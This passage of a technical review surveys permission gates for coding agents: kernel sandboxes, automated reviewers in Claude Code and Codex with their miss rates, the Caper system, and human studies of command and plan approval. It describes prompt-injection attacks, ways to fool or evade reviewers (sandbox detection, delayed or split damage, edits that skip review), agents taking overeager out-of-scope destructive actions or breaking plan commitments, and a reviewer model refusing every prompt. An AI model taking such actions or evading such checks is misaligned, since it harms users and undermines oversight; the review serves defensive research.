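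ActPlane's labels let a kernel check detect some combinations of actions that break a policy, such as reading a secret file and then opening a connection. Errico therefore goes too far in claiming, in the specification, that a kernel check alone can't detect such violations. But the labels don't show what the user intended, so Errico's argument holds on that point.

Several designs therefore make the judgement outside the kernel and have the kernel enforce it. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) first checks each tool call against fixed rules. If the case is unclear or the stakes are high, a language model judges whether the call fits the user's goal. The system then lists the files and network addresses that the tool may use, and loads the list into eBPF before the tool starts. Child processes inherit the list, and the system pauses any process that goes outside it. A test script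 could then use the project folder and the test server but not the old database's file.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawLess*, have people make the judgement in advance, about kinds of files. Their system assumes that every agent will eventually turn malicious. A solver checks that the settings agree with the written policy, and a compiler turns the policy into rules for individual system calls. One of their rules takes away outgoing connections once the agent has read a sensitive file:

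$$\mathrm{Read}\in P(e_f,\mathrm{Agent},t)\;\Rightarrow\;\Box\,\neg\,\mathrm{Write}\in P(e_s,\mathrm{Agent})$$

Here $P$ is the set of permissions, $e_f$ is the sensitive file, $e_s$ is an outgoing socket, and $\Box$ means "from then on". If the agent uses its permission to read the file at time $t$, it may never again write to the socket. An agent whose model runs on a provider's servers needs a connection to them on every turn, so a real deployment would presumably have to exempt that connection. The file's contents could then still reach the provider. Lu and colleagues report no measurements of how well the system works.

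None of these designs can correct a bad judgement. A model given only the testing subagent's history, where the deletion looks authorised, would put the old database on the list, and the kernel would allow the deletion. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats it as an open research problem whether a policy captures what the user meant.

Zheng and colleagues instead connect the two levels after the fact. AgentSight records an agent's exchanges with its model as well as its system calls, and matches them by timing, by process, and by the file names and commands that appear in both. A second language model then reads the combined record. In one test, a planted instruction led an agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model recognised the attack. AgentSight slowed the agent by 2.9% on average, but it only monitors and doesn't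 block anything.

### Subagents inside and outside the process tree

Kernel restrictions pass down the process tree, the record of which process started which. If the orchestrator starts the testing subagent as a separate process on the same machine, the subagent and all its commands inherit the orchestrator's restrictions. ActPlane also lets an agent add rules for one branch of the tree, but not remove inherited ones. For example, an added rule could let the editing subagent write only to the source code.

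A subagent can share a process with other agents. Zou and colleagues describe AIOS, which can run several agents as threads inside one server process. ContractWarden keeps one set of restrictions for all threads in a process, so it would treat those agents as one. AgentKernel avoids this problem by giving each subagent its own process tree.

Subagents also exchange data through files and messages, which inheritance from parent to child doesn't cover. ContractWarden tracks some of these exchanges. A person marks files that processes may read but not send over the network. If one process reads such a file and writes to a second file, any process that reads the second file loses network access too. The system passed all 570 runs of its 19 security tests, which cover the routes it was built to track.

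A check on system calls covers only the machine it runs on. If the orchestrator sends the testing to an agent at an outside company, the local kernel handles only a connection and some data. The agent deletes the database under a different kernel, with whatever rules that company has chosen. Zou and colleagues make the same point about OpenFang, which enforces restrictions on the agents it hosts but can't control the model calls, memory or tools of an outside agent that connects to it.

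The user's side can still refuse the connection, or treat the request to the outside agent as an action that needs approval. Codex takes the second approach with connected apps, whose actions its local sandbox can't contain. Codex always asks for approval if a tool's own description marks it as destructive. A testing service that can delete databases but isn't marked as destructive wouldn't trigger that rule.

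## How well do automatic reviewers judge single tool calls?

A language model can read both a proposed deletion and the user's request and judge whether they match, which the kernel can't do. Claude Code and Codex use such a model to approve tool calls in place of the user. Published false negative rates for Codex's reviewer alone range from 0.7% to 93%. Differences between product versions may explain some of that spread, but much of it depends on what each test counts as dangerous and how much information the reviewer has about what the user wants.

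### Which calls reach auto mode's reviewer

At launch, auto mode sorted tool calls into three tiers, as Anthropic describes:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run without review. So do commands that the user has approved in advance.
2. File edits inside the project folder also run without review, because version control lets the user inspect them later.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, new subagents and file operations outside the project.

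Advance approvals can let dangerous commands through without review. Auto mode suspends the broadest approvals, such as permission to run any Python command, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run `npm test`. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can still let through a destructive argument. In the payments job, if the user has approved the test command in advance and the test script deletes the old database, the reviewer never judges the deletion. A setting can send nearly all shell commands to the reviewer, but the agent then has to wait for a decision on each one.

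The reviewer works in two stages. It first decides in a single token whether to block the action, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, it reads the same material again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Only the last instruction differs between the two prompts, so the model can reuse most of its earlier computation. Anthropic launched the reviewer on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and now runs it on Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

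The current rules form an order of precedence. A few "hard" rules, such as the one against sending private data outside, apply whatever the user has said. "Soft" rules cover destructive actions such as a force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch on the server. Listed exceptions can override a soft rule, and so can a user who describes the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, while "clean up the repo" is too vague to do so.

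Anthropic also revises the rules. At launch they blocked direct pushes to main, but the current defaults allow such pushes in the repository where the agent is working. Error rates from different months are therefore based on slightly different definitions of a dangerous action.

### What the reviewer reads

Anthropic chose to show the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls after trying other combinations. When the reviewer also read the agent's prose and the tools' outputs, it did worse on a test set of overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's own account less influence over the decision. A reviewer that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

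Anthropic argues that the reviewer rarely needs to see tool outputs. If a file tells the agent to send its secret settings to an outside address, the reviewer never reads the file, but it can see the agent try to send the settings and object. A separate probe scans tool outputs before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they seem to contain planted instructions. To succeed, an attacker has to get past the probe, mislead the agent, and get it to issue a command that looks like something the user wanted. A subagent's history can make almost any assigned task look like something the user wanted, so Anthropic adds separate checks at handoffs.

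### Auto mode's error rates at launch

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error | After the first stage | After both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

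The second stage reads only what the first has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything new. Let $f_1$ and $m_1$ be the false positive and false negative rates of the first stage. Let $f_2$ be the share of its false alarms that the second stage upholds, and $m_2$ the share of correctly flagged actions that the second stage releases. Then the rates for the whole reviewer are

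$$\mathrm{FPR} = f_1 f_2, \qquad \mathrm{FNR} = m_1 + (1-m_1)\,m_2$$

The launch figures imply that careful reasoning cleared about 95% of the quick check's false alarms ($f_2$ is about 5%), but also cleared about 11% of the overeager actions that the quick check had caught ($m_2$ is about 11%).

The 17% miss rate is about nine misses out of 52, with a standard 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage, which probably makes the measured miss rate a little too low.

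In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated the user's consent as broader than it was. For example, it identified a command as a force-push but accepted "clean up the PR" as permission for it. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as approval for the new one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

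Anthropic considers auto mode, with its 17% miss rate, a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve each action by hand.

### Codex's reviewer at the sandbox boundary

Auto-review judges only requests to go beyond Codex's sandbox, such as a blocked network connection, a file edit outside the permitted folders or a visit to a new website. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, it judged 720, each of which would have interrupted the user under manual approval. It denied seven of them. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases, and stopped and asked the user in the other three.

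A low number of interruptions is useful only if the 713 approvals were right, and the snapshot has no figures on that. Trębacz and colleagues measured accuracy separately. Among real requests that users had approved in March 2026, Auto-review approved 99.1%. If users had approved only harmless actions, its false positive rate would be 0.9% per reviewed action. The share of denied actions is 0.07% when actions inside the sandbox are also counted. This larger denominator makes the same denials look more than ten times rarer, so neither figure is directly comparable with auto mode's 0.4%.

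OpenAI's internal traffic contains few dangerous actions, so the researchers used synthetic cases to test how often the reviewer missed them. The reviewer, which then ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort, denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of actions that followed planted instructions to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, but 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious enough, and the researchers often agreed. The reviewer scored 96.1% on the hard part of a third test, MonitoringBench, where it had to reject only one action in a trajectory to succeed.

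With each denial, the agent receives a reason and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome another way. OpenAI also stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees can approve one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may deny it again.

OpenAI doesn't present Auto-review as a guarantee. Human and automated testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands the user hadn't consented to. Trębacz and colleagues also say that it isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its aims, which could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

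### Auto mode on ambiguous requests

Users often do not specify the limits of a request. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 such requests. In each, a user asked an agent to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files. The researchers varied how directly the request was worded, how many targets it covered and whether the environment was low-risk or high-risk. For every request, an answer key listed the targets the agent was allowed to change.

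For example, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The cluster has several jobs with similar names, some of which belong to a colleague. Cancelling the user's old job is correct, but cancelling a colleague's job for the same ticket is out of scope.

The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus labeled each action by comparing it with the answer key, and a human who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

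| Actions | Out of scope | Of these, allowed | Permitted by the key | Of these, blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 253 | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the reviewer judged | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits inside the project | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |

By design, the reviewer did not check file edits, which made up 36.8% of all actions. The agent made many of these edits because it couldn't find the usual command for a task. To delete a stored file, for example, it removed the file's entry from `objects.json`, where the test environment kept its list of stored files. The reviewer would have checked the same deletion if the agent had used a shell command. The exact share is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers had put these lists inside the project folder. But some real projects keep the settings of live systems in ordinary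 files, where an edit can do as much damage as a command.

Even among the actions it judged, the reviewer allowed most that were out of scope and blocked nearly a third of those that were permitted. Ji and colleagues suspect that it reacts to how large an operation looks and does not establish whether the user authorised the target. The overall miss rate was 94.4% when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered the widest range. This is weak evidence, since the confidence intervals overlap and the mix of tasks also changed. The effect of risk on false alarms was clearer. Auto mode blocked 9.2% of permitted actions in the low-risk environments and 34.8% in the high-risk ones, while the miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

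The agent finished 32.8% of the tasks correctly and safely in auto mode, compared with 29.7% with no permission checks. The whole gain came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the reviewer stopped some unauthorised restarts in production. Results didn't change for branches and jobs, and got slightly worse for stored files.

The 81.0% is compatible with Anthropic's 17% because the two tests used different kinds of actions. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work and had alarmed someone, so many of them probably looked obviously wrong. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side under similar names. Catching a wrong cancellation requires knowing who owns each job, which may appear only in the tool outputs the reviewer doesn't read. Neither figure estimates how often auto mode fails for a typical user, since that depends on how many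 requests resemble each test.

### Rules that nobody had stated

Ji and colleagues dropped the word "my" from the widest requests, which asked the agent to cancel "the stale jobs". The answer key still allowed the agent to cancel only the user's own jobs. A reasonable objection is that a reviewer can't enforce a limit it has never seen.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with a third coding agent, Qwen Code, on the same 128 requests. They set Codex to require approval for changes inside the sandbox too. Claude Code's reviewer allowed 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's allowed 93% and Qwen Code's allowed 80%. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than in-scope ones.

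Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output. The researchers then added one sentence to each request that stated the limits. For example, the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to the user Alex and to the login component. They gave the reviewers the same actions again, with and without the added sentence.

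| Reviewer | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Misses and false alarms both fell, which is unusual because a reviewer that only becomes stricter misses less but raises more false alarms. The exact figures for Claude Code are uncertain because it had only 24 out-of-scope actions. Its reviewer missed 13 of them during the original tasks, then 10 and 16 when the researchers resubmitted the same actions under the original requests.

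The answer key alone does not explain the misses. Under Anthropic's own standard, whatever the agent chooses by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A reviewer that applied this strictly would have blocked the cancellation of a job that nobody had named, but also many cancellations that the user wanted. In such cases, the cautious response is probably to ask the user.

Stronger models didn't solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues replaced Codex's reviewer with GPT-5.6 Sol, misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and a larger model for Qwen Code made almost no difference. As the reviewer in Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer any of the 197 second-stage prompts. Claude Code blocks an action when the reviewer gives no verdict, so misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

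Showing the reviewer tool outputs helped only when the limits were clear. Yang and colleagues tested ten model settings with a common procedure. Under the original requests, the miss rate was 58% without tool outputs and 62% with them. With the limits stated, adding the outputs reduced it from 9% to 2%. The reduction was largest for job cancellations, from 60% to 4%, because the command often contains only a number and the outputs showed whose job it referred to. Hiding outputs from the reviewer therefore has a real drawback. The test didn't measure the benefit of hiding them, since nobody had planted instructions in the outputs.

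Codex's reviewer still approved some actions that it had rated as poorly authorised. It rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it rated authorisation as low for 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. It blocked all 46 that it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk. It usually approved them because it judged the action small or reversible, though someone affected, such as a colleague whose job the agent cancelled, might disagree.

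The added sentence helped the agents as well. When all three repeated the 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action, so the reviewers had nothing to catch. But Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the answer key, so the stated limits were complete and correct. Users would have to think of the limits themselves, and the researchers didn't test partial or mistaken ones. Claude Code users can use the project's instruction file, which both the agent and the reviewer read, to state limits that apply to every job.

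In the payments job, a rule that agents may delete only databases they created would rule out deleting the old test database, but the reviewer would still need to find out who created it.

### Hardening, and evidence from real sessions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a two-week trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and gave Anthropic a set of attacks that the reviewer had missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more context, such as whether a repository is public and the state of its files. It also added rules about where confidential data may go.

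Apollo then tested the new version of the reviewer on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on unseen attacks is more persuasive, because Anthropic could have fitted its changes to the shared ones.

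These attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects from Claude unprompted, and resisting them is a different skill from working out what a vague request permits. Yang and colleagues tested a post-hardening version of Claude Code, and its reviewer still allowed 54% of the out-of-scope actions.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

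Unlike the benchmarks, this comparison covers actual work. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the share with serious harm will look smaller there even if the reviewer prevents no harm. Anthropic's controlled study with 1,053 human testers avoids self-selection.

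Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well agents resist planted instructions, using 72 attacks tried ten times each. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models, so auto mode's reviewer had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, 19.03% succeeded, so Auto-review prevented about two thirds of the successful attacks. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

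### Judging what a command does

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. What `clean` deletes depends on the project's Makefile, a file of build instructions. It could delete the build folder, or it could delete the source code and the repository's history. A reviewer that reads only the request and the command can't tell which it will delete.

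Auto mode now gets some help with this. Before a Git command that could discard uncommitted work, the reviewer sees the current state of the repository, and therefore what the user might lose. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, go much further with Caper, a system that runs every shell command before deciding whether to allow it:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
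2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, records the system calls and holds back the output.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections, reads of passwords or keys, and output. For small text files, the report includes the changed lines.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's request and the conversation so far, including tool outputs.
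5. If the model allows the command, the container keeps its new state and the agent receives the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

An allowed command runs only once. Condensing the record of system calls into a report matters because a typical command's record is long and mostly routine. The median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw record.

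Wu and colleagues used two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which reasonable-looking work can leak a password, delete data or weaken security. They built the other, YoloFS-Ext, by hiding harmful behavior in a tool that the user asks the agent to run. Each of its 102 dangerous tasks has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin is always a false alarm.

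| System | SABER tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the two rows that used Claude Code, since they differ only in the approval step. Both ran the agent on GLM-5.3-Flash and the reviewer on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the auto mode row reflects Anthropic's rules and design but not its usual model. The design of YoloFS-Ext favours Caper, because every dangerous task hides its harm from anyone who reads only the command. SABER is closer to a neutral test, although the researchers revised its scoring to remove false positives. On SABER, the improvement inside Claude Code is smaller, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

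Further tests on YoloFS-Ext suggest that the main benefit of reporting a command's observed effects is fewer false alarms, because a model that has to guess the effects tends to block harmless versions too. Without the report, a reviewer that read the whole conversation let harm through in 17.6% of dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of their safe twins. When the same model first predicted the command's effects from the files involved, it let harm through in 3.9% of dangerous tasks but still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With the observed effects, it let harm through in 7.8% of dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the safe twins.

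The quality of the reviewer still matters. With a weaker model, the report reduced false alarms from 53.9% to 4.9% but increased harm from 25.5% to 33.3%. The strong model did best when it read only the command and the report, with 1.0% harm and no false alarms. The harms in YoloFS-Ext are blatant, such as source code replaced by a comment, so the conversation may have mainly been a distraction. A reviewer would presumably need to see the request when the same deletion could be either wanted or unwanted.

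One of the competing systems, YoloFS, also tracks changes to files, but it shows them to the agent only after the command has run and relies on the agent to undo any damage. The agent can restore a file, but some actions, such as sending a password, can't be undone. In 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks, the agent never undid anything, and 33 of those ended in harm. On SABER, 21.2% of tasks under YoloFS ended in harm, slightly more than with no approval.

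Caper adds little delay or expense. The sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one. Model fees were $0.019 per task, compared with $0.017 for the same reviewer without a report.

Caper can undo only what happens inside the container, which is the harder restriction. If the old test database in the payments job is a local file, the report will show that the file has disappeared. If the database is on a server, Caper has to cut the connection during the trial run, which would also stop the tests that need the server. Wu and colleagues suggest a recording proxy that intercepts outgoing requests and returns placeholder answers, but tests that need real data from the server would probably still fail.

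Caper also judges only shell commands, so it would miss the direct file edits that auto mode missed in the tests by Ji and colleagues. Each report describes a single execution, so an attacker could try to evade Caper with a tool that detects the sandbox, waits until later to do its damage, or spreads the damage over several commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper in this way.

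## Do people review plans better than individual commands?

When no automatic reviewer makes the decision, a coding agent usually asks its user, who may approve commands one by one or approve a whole plan before the work begins. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than commands. This could be because people review plans more carefully, but there seems to be no published experiment that tests this by planting the same danger in plans and in commands and counting how often people catch it.

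### What products ask people to approve

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 21 agent products as of April 2026, before auto mode became the default in Claude Code. Fifteen pause during the work to ask a person for approval.

| What the person approves | Examples | What the person sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
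| One command | Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub's Copilot CLI | in Claude Code, the text of the command |
| One use of a tool | ChatGPT Actions | little more than a question about whether to allow the action |
| A plan | Devin, a coding agent | an outline of the work, and later the changed code |
| A whole session | Copilot CLI's session-wide permissions | none of the later actions |
| A step outside the sandbox | Codex, Gemini CLI | in Gemini CLI, the request and why it is risky |

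Prompts to approve single commands are the most common and show the least information. Plans and previews of changed files show more, but fewer products ask people to approve them. What people approve and how much they see therefore tend to change together, so if people do review plans well, it may be because they see more information.

Many commands run without a person reviewing them. A user who clicks "always allow" approves every later command of the same kind, and Wang and colleagues note that most products make it easy to widen such permissions and hard to narrow them. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users have either switched off permission checks at some point or told it not to ask again about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

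### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure how well people review the prompts they do see. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

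The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The usual explanation is approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts start to accept them without reading them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability. Fatigue could explain why the share of dangerous commands the testers caught fell from 17% to 5%, but not why they missed about 83% even early on.

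Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Auto mode missed 116 commands in total, so the testers caught only about 5% of its misses. Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

The sample is large enough that chance matters little (a 95% confidence interval for the 13.6% runs from roughly 12% to 16%). The setting matters more, because the testers were not working on their own projects and so had little to lose and no history with the files. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they adjust their scrutiny to the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they have. A developer whose own production database is at stake would probably read more closely than a tester. But the testers may have been more careful than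 usual because they thought someone was evaluating them, which developers at work don't usually think.

Each tester also met only one dangerous command, so the study measures whether people notice a rare, unexpected danger and can't show whether they become more careful after catching one. The commands were clearly dangerous, which made them a relatively easy test for auto mode. It did much worse on the vague requests that Yang and colleagues used. Anthropic gives no figures from this study for harmless commands that the testers or auto mode refused, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

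### When people catch more

People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions over a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6% of these overreaches. The prompts were in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal, so participants had good reason to stay alert.

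Deciding in advance did not help. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that reviewed every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask about an action beyond the request, they approved it 133 times out of 199. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but this did not make them stricter. Yan recruited part of this group later without random assignment, which somewhat weakens the comparison.

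The content of the prompt also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied actions that look harmless until the reviewer knows what came before. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, and the request doesn't show where the file's contents came from.

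The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer judged six unsafe and six harmless actions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% |
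| The same facts, linked to a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Reviewers in all four groups judged one action at a time, yet the fullest view more than halved unsafe approvals. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of organising it is less certain, because the adjusted difference between the last two rows was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. As in Yan's experiment, unsafe actions were far more common than in ordinary work, so reviewers would probably perform worse in practice than these rates suggest.

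### Rejecting 3% of commands and 39% of plans

Anthropic reports that, in everyday use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's individual permission prompts and 39% of its plans. It sees this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more.

But a rejection rate depends on more than scrutiny. Let $p$ be the share of items that have a real problem, $d$ the share of those that users reject, and $f$ the share of sound items that they reject anyway. The rejection rate is then

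$$r = p\,d + (1-p)\,f$$

Users could reject 3% of commands because 3% had a problem and they caught every one, or because they refused 3% at random. The tester study provides an estimate of $d$ for commands, at least for clearly dangerous ones in an artificial setting, but nobody has published a comparable figure for plans.

Users also have more reasons to reject a plan, because it contains many choices and a user who dislikes one may send back the whole plan. Suppose users object to each step of a plan 3% of the time, independently of the other steps. They would then reject $1 - 0.97^{16}$, or about 39%, of plans with 16 steps, without reading any step more carefully than they read a command. Real objections aren't independent, but the calculation shows that the size of the unit alone could produce a gap this large.

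Many objections to plans have little to do with danger. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, recorded what 16 developers said to Claude Code or Codex while reviewing plans. In the products' ordinary plan modes, the developers made 54 requests or comments. Of these, 20 corrected the software's behaviour, constrained the implementation or asked for tests and evidence. Another 14 asked for clarification or more detail, 12 concerned the plan's presentation, and 8 steered the agent or the session. Rejection rates also differ between products. Felder and colleagues cite a deployment of HULA, another coding system, where engineers approved 82% of the plans.

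The 39% shows that users often read plans closely enough to disagree with them, but not that they would notice a dangerous step.

### How people read plans

Felder and colleagues also interviewed ten software practitioners, and six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or passed straight through them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then checked the code line by line. Another described pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" after repeated requests for confirmation.

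Reading closely has limits too, because a plan can rest on an unstated false assumption. One practitioner saw a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction that another team had documented deep in its wiki.

The researchers built Waypoint to address these problems. It marks the assumptions and decisions in a plan, lets the user comment on each, and lists the tests the finished work must pass. Each of the 16 developers planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode. With Waypoint, they made 20 requests for tests or evidence, compared with 6 in the ordinary mode, and 15 corrections to the software's behaviour, compared with 7. Reviewing and revising a plan took about twice as long with Waypoint. The developers were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan on its own, but they did not score significantly better on a short comprehension quiz. In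 seven of the 32 sessions, they made no requests or comments.

That experiment compared two ways of presenting plans. Other user studies compare review at different times but don't measure how often people catch a danger. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) had 48 participants try both confirming an agent's work at intermediate points and confirming it only at the end. Intermediate confirmation reduced the time to finish a task by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. But someone could finish sooner by catching mistakes early and still overlook a dangerous command.

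More detail doesn't guarantee better review. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read a step-by-step record of an agent's work missed small errors with large effects. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) had to find defects an agent had left in work that seemed complete. They resolved 27.8% of the defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, which suggests people can improve within a single study.

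A direct test would show the same dangerous step to one group in a plan and to another in a request to approve a command. The step would have to be equally rare in both, and the test would also have to count refusals of harmless steps. But the result would apply only to dangers visible in a plan. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later command. In the payments job, the plan might say that an agent will run the tests on the test server, while the name of the old database appears only in the command that deletes it.

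### When the agent departs from the plan

Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans without supervision, then traced 51 commitments that the developers had added during review. Agents followed 11 of the 18 commitments in ordinary plans and 31 of the 33 in Waypoint plans. Waypoint also tells the agent to attach evidence that it has met each criterion, which may have helped. The numbers are small and the two sets contain different kinds of commitments, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much Waypoint helps.

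Six of the seven broken commitments in ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in small steps. These are mostly duties to act, which a gate can't enforce just by blocking actions. Every implementation passed the researchers' acceptance tests, including one that stopped after the server-side work and left out the planned changes to the website and mobile app.

Approving a plan can also weaken the later review. One of the practitioners barely checked the finished code because the plan had already covered it. That saves time if the agent follows the plan, but it removes the check that would show whether the agent did.

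Some departures from the plan are necessary, because an agent may discover halfway through that part of it won't work. Felder and colleagues recommend asking for approval again when the scope, assumptions or evidence change. The payments library's upgrade could then continue under the original approval, while the new order to delete a database would need new approval. The system therefore needs a way to detect that the order is new.

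### When the software doesn't follow the decision

Software can misapply even a clear decision about one exact action. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether approved actions happened and rejected ones did not.

The researchers ran each of three models through 100 simulated retail cases twice, once with the action approved and once with it rejected. No model carried out a rejected action, and the models completed 293 of the 300 approved cases. In some of the other seven, the model requested approval again after receiving it.

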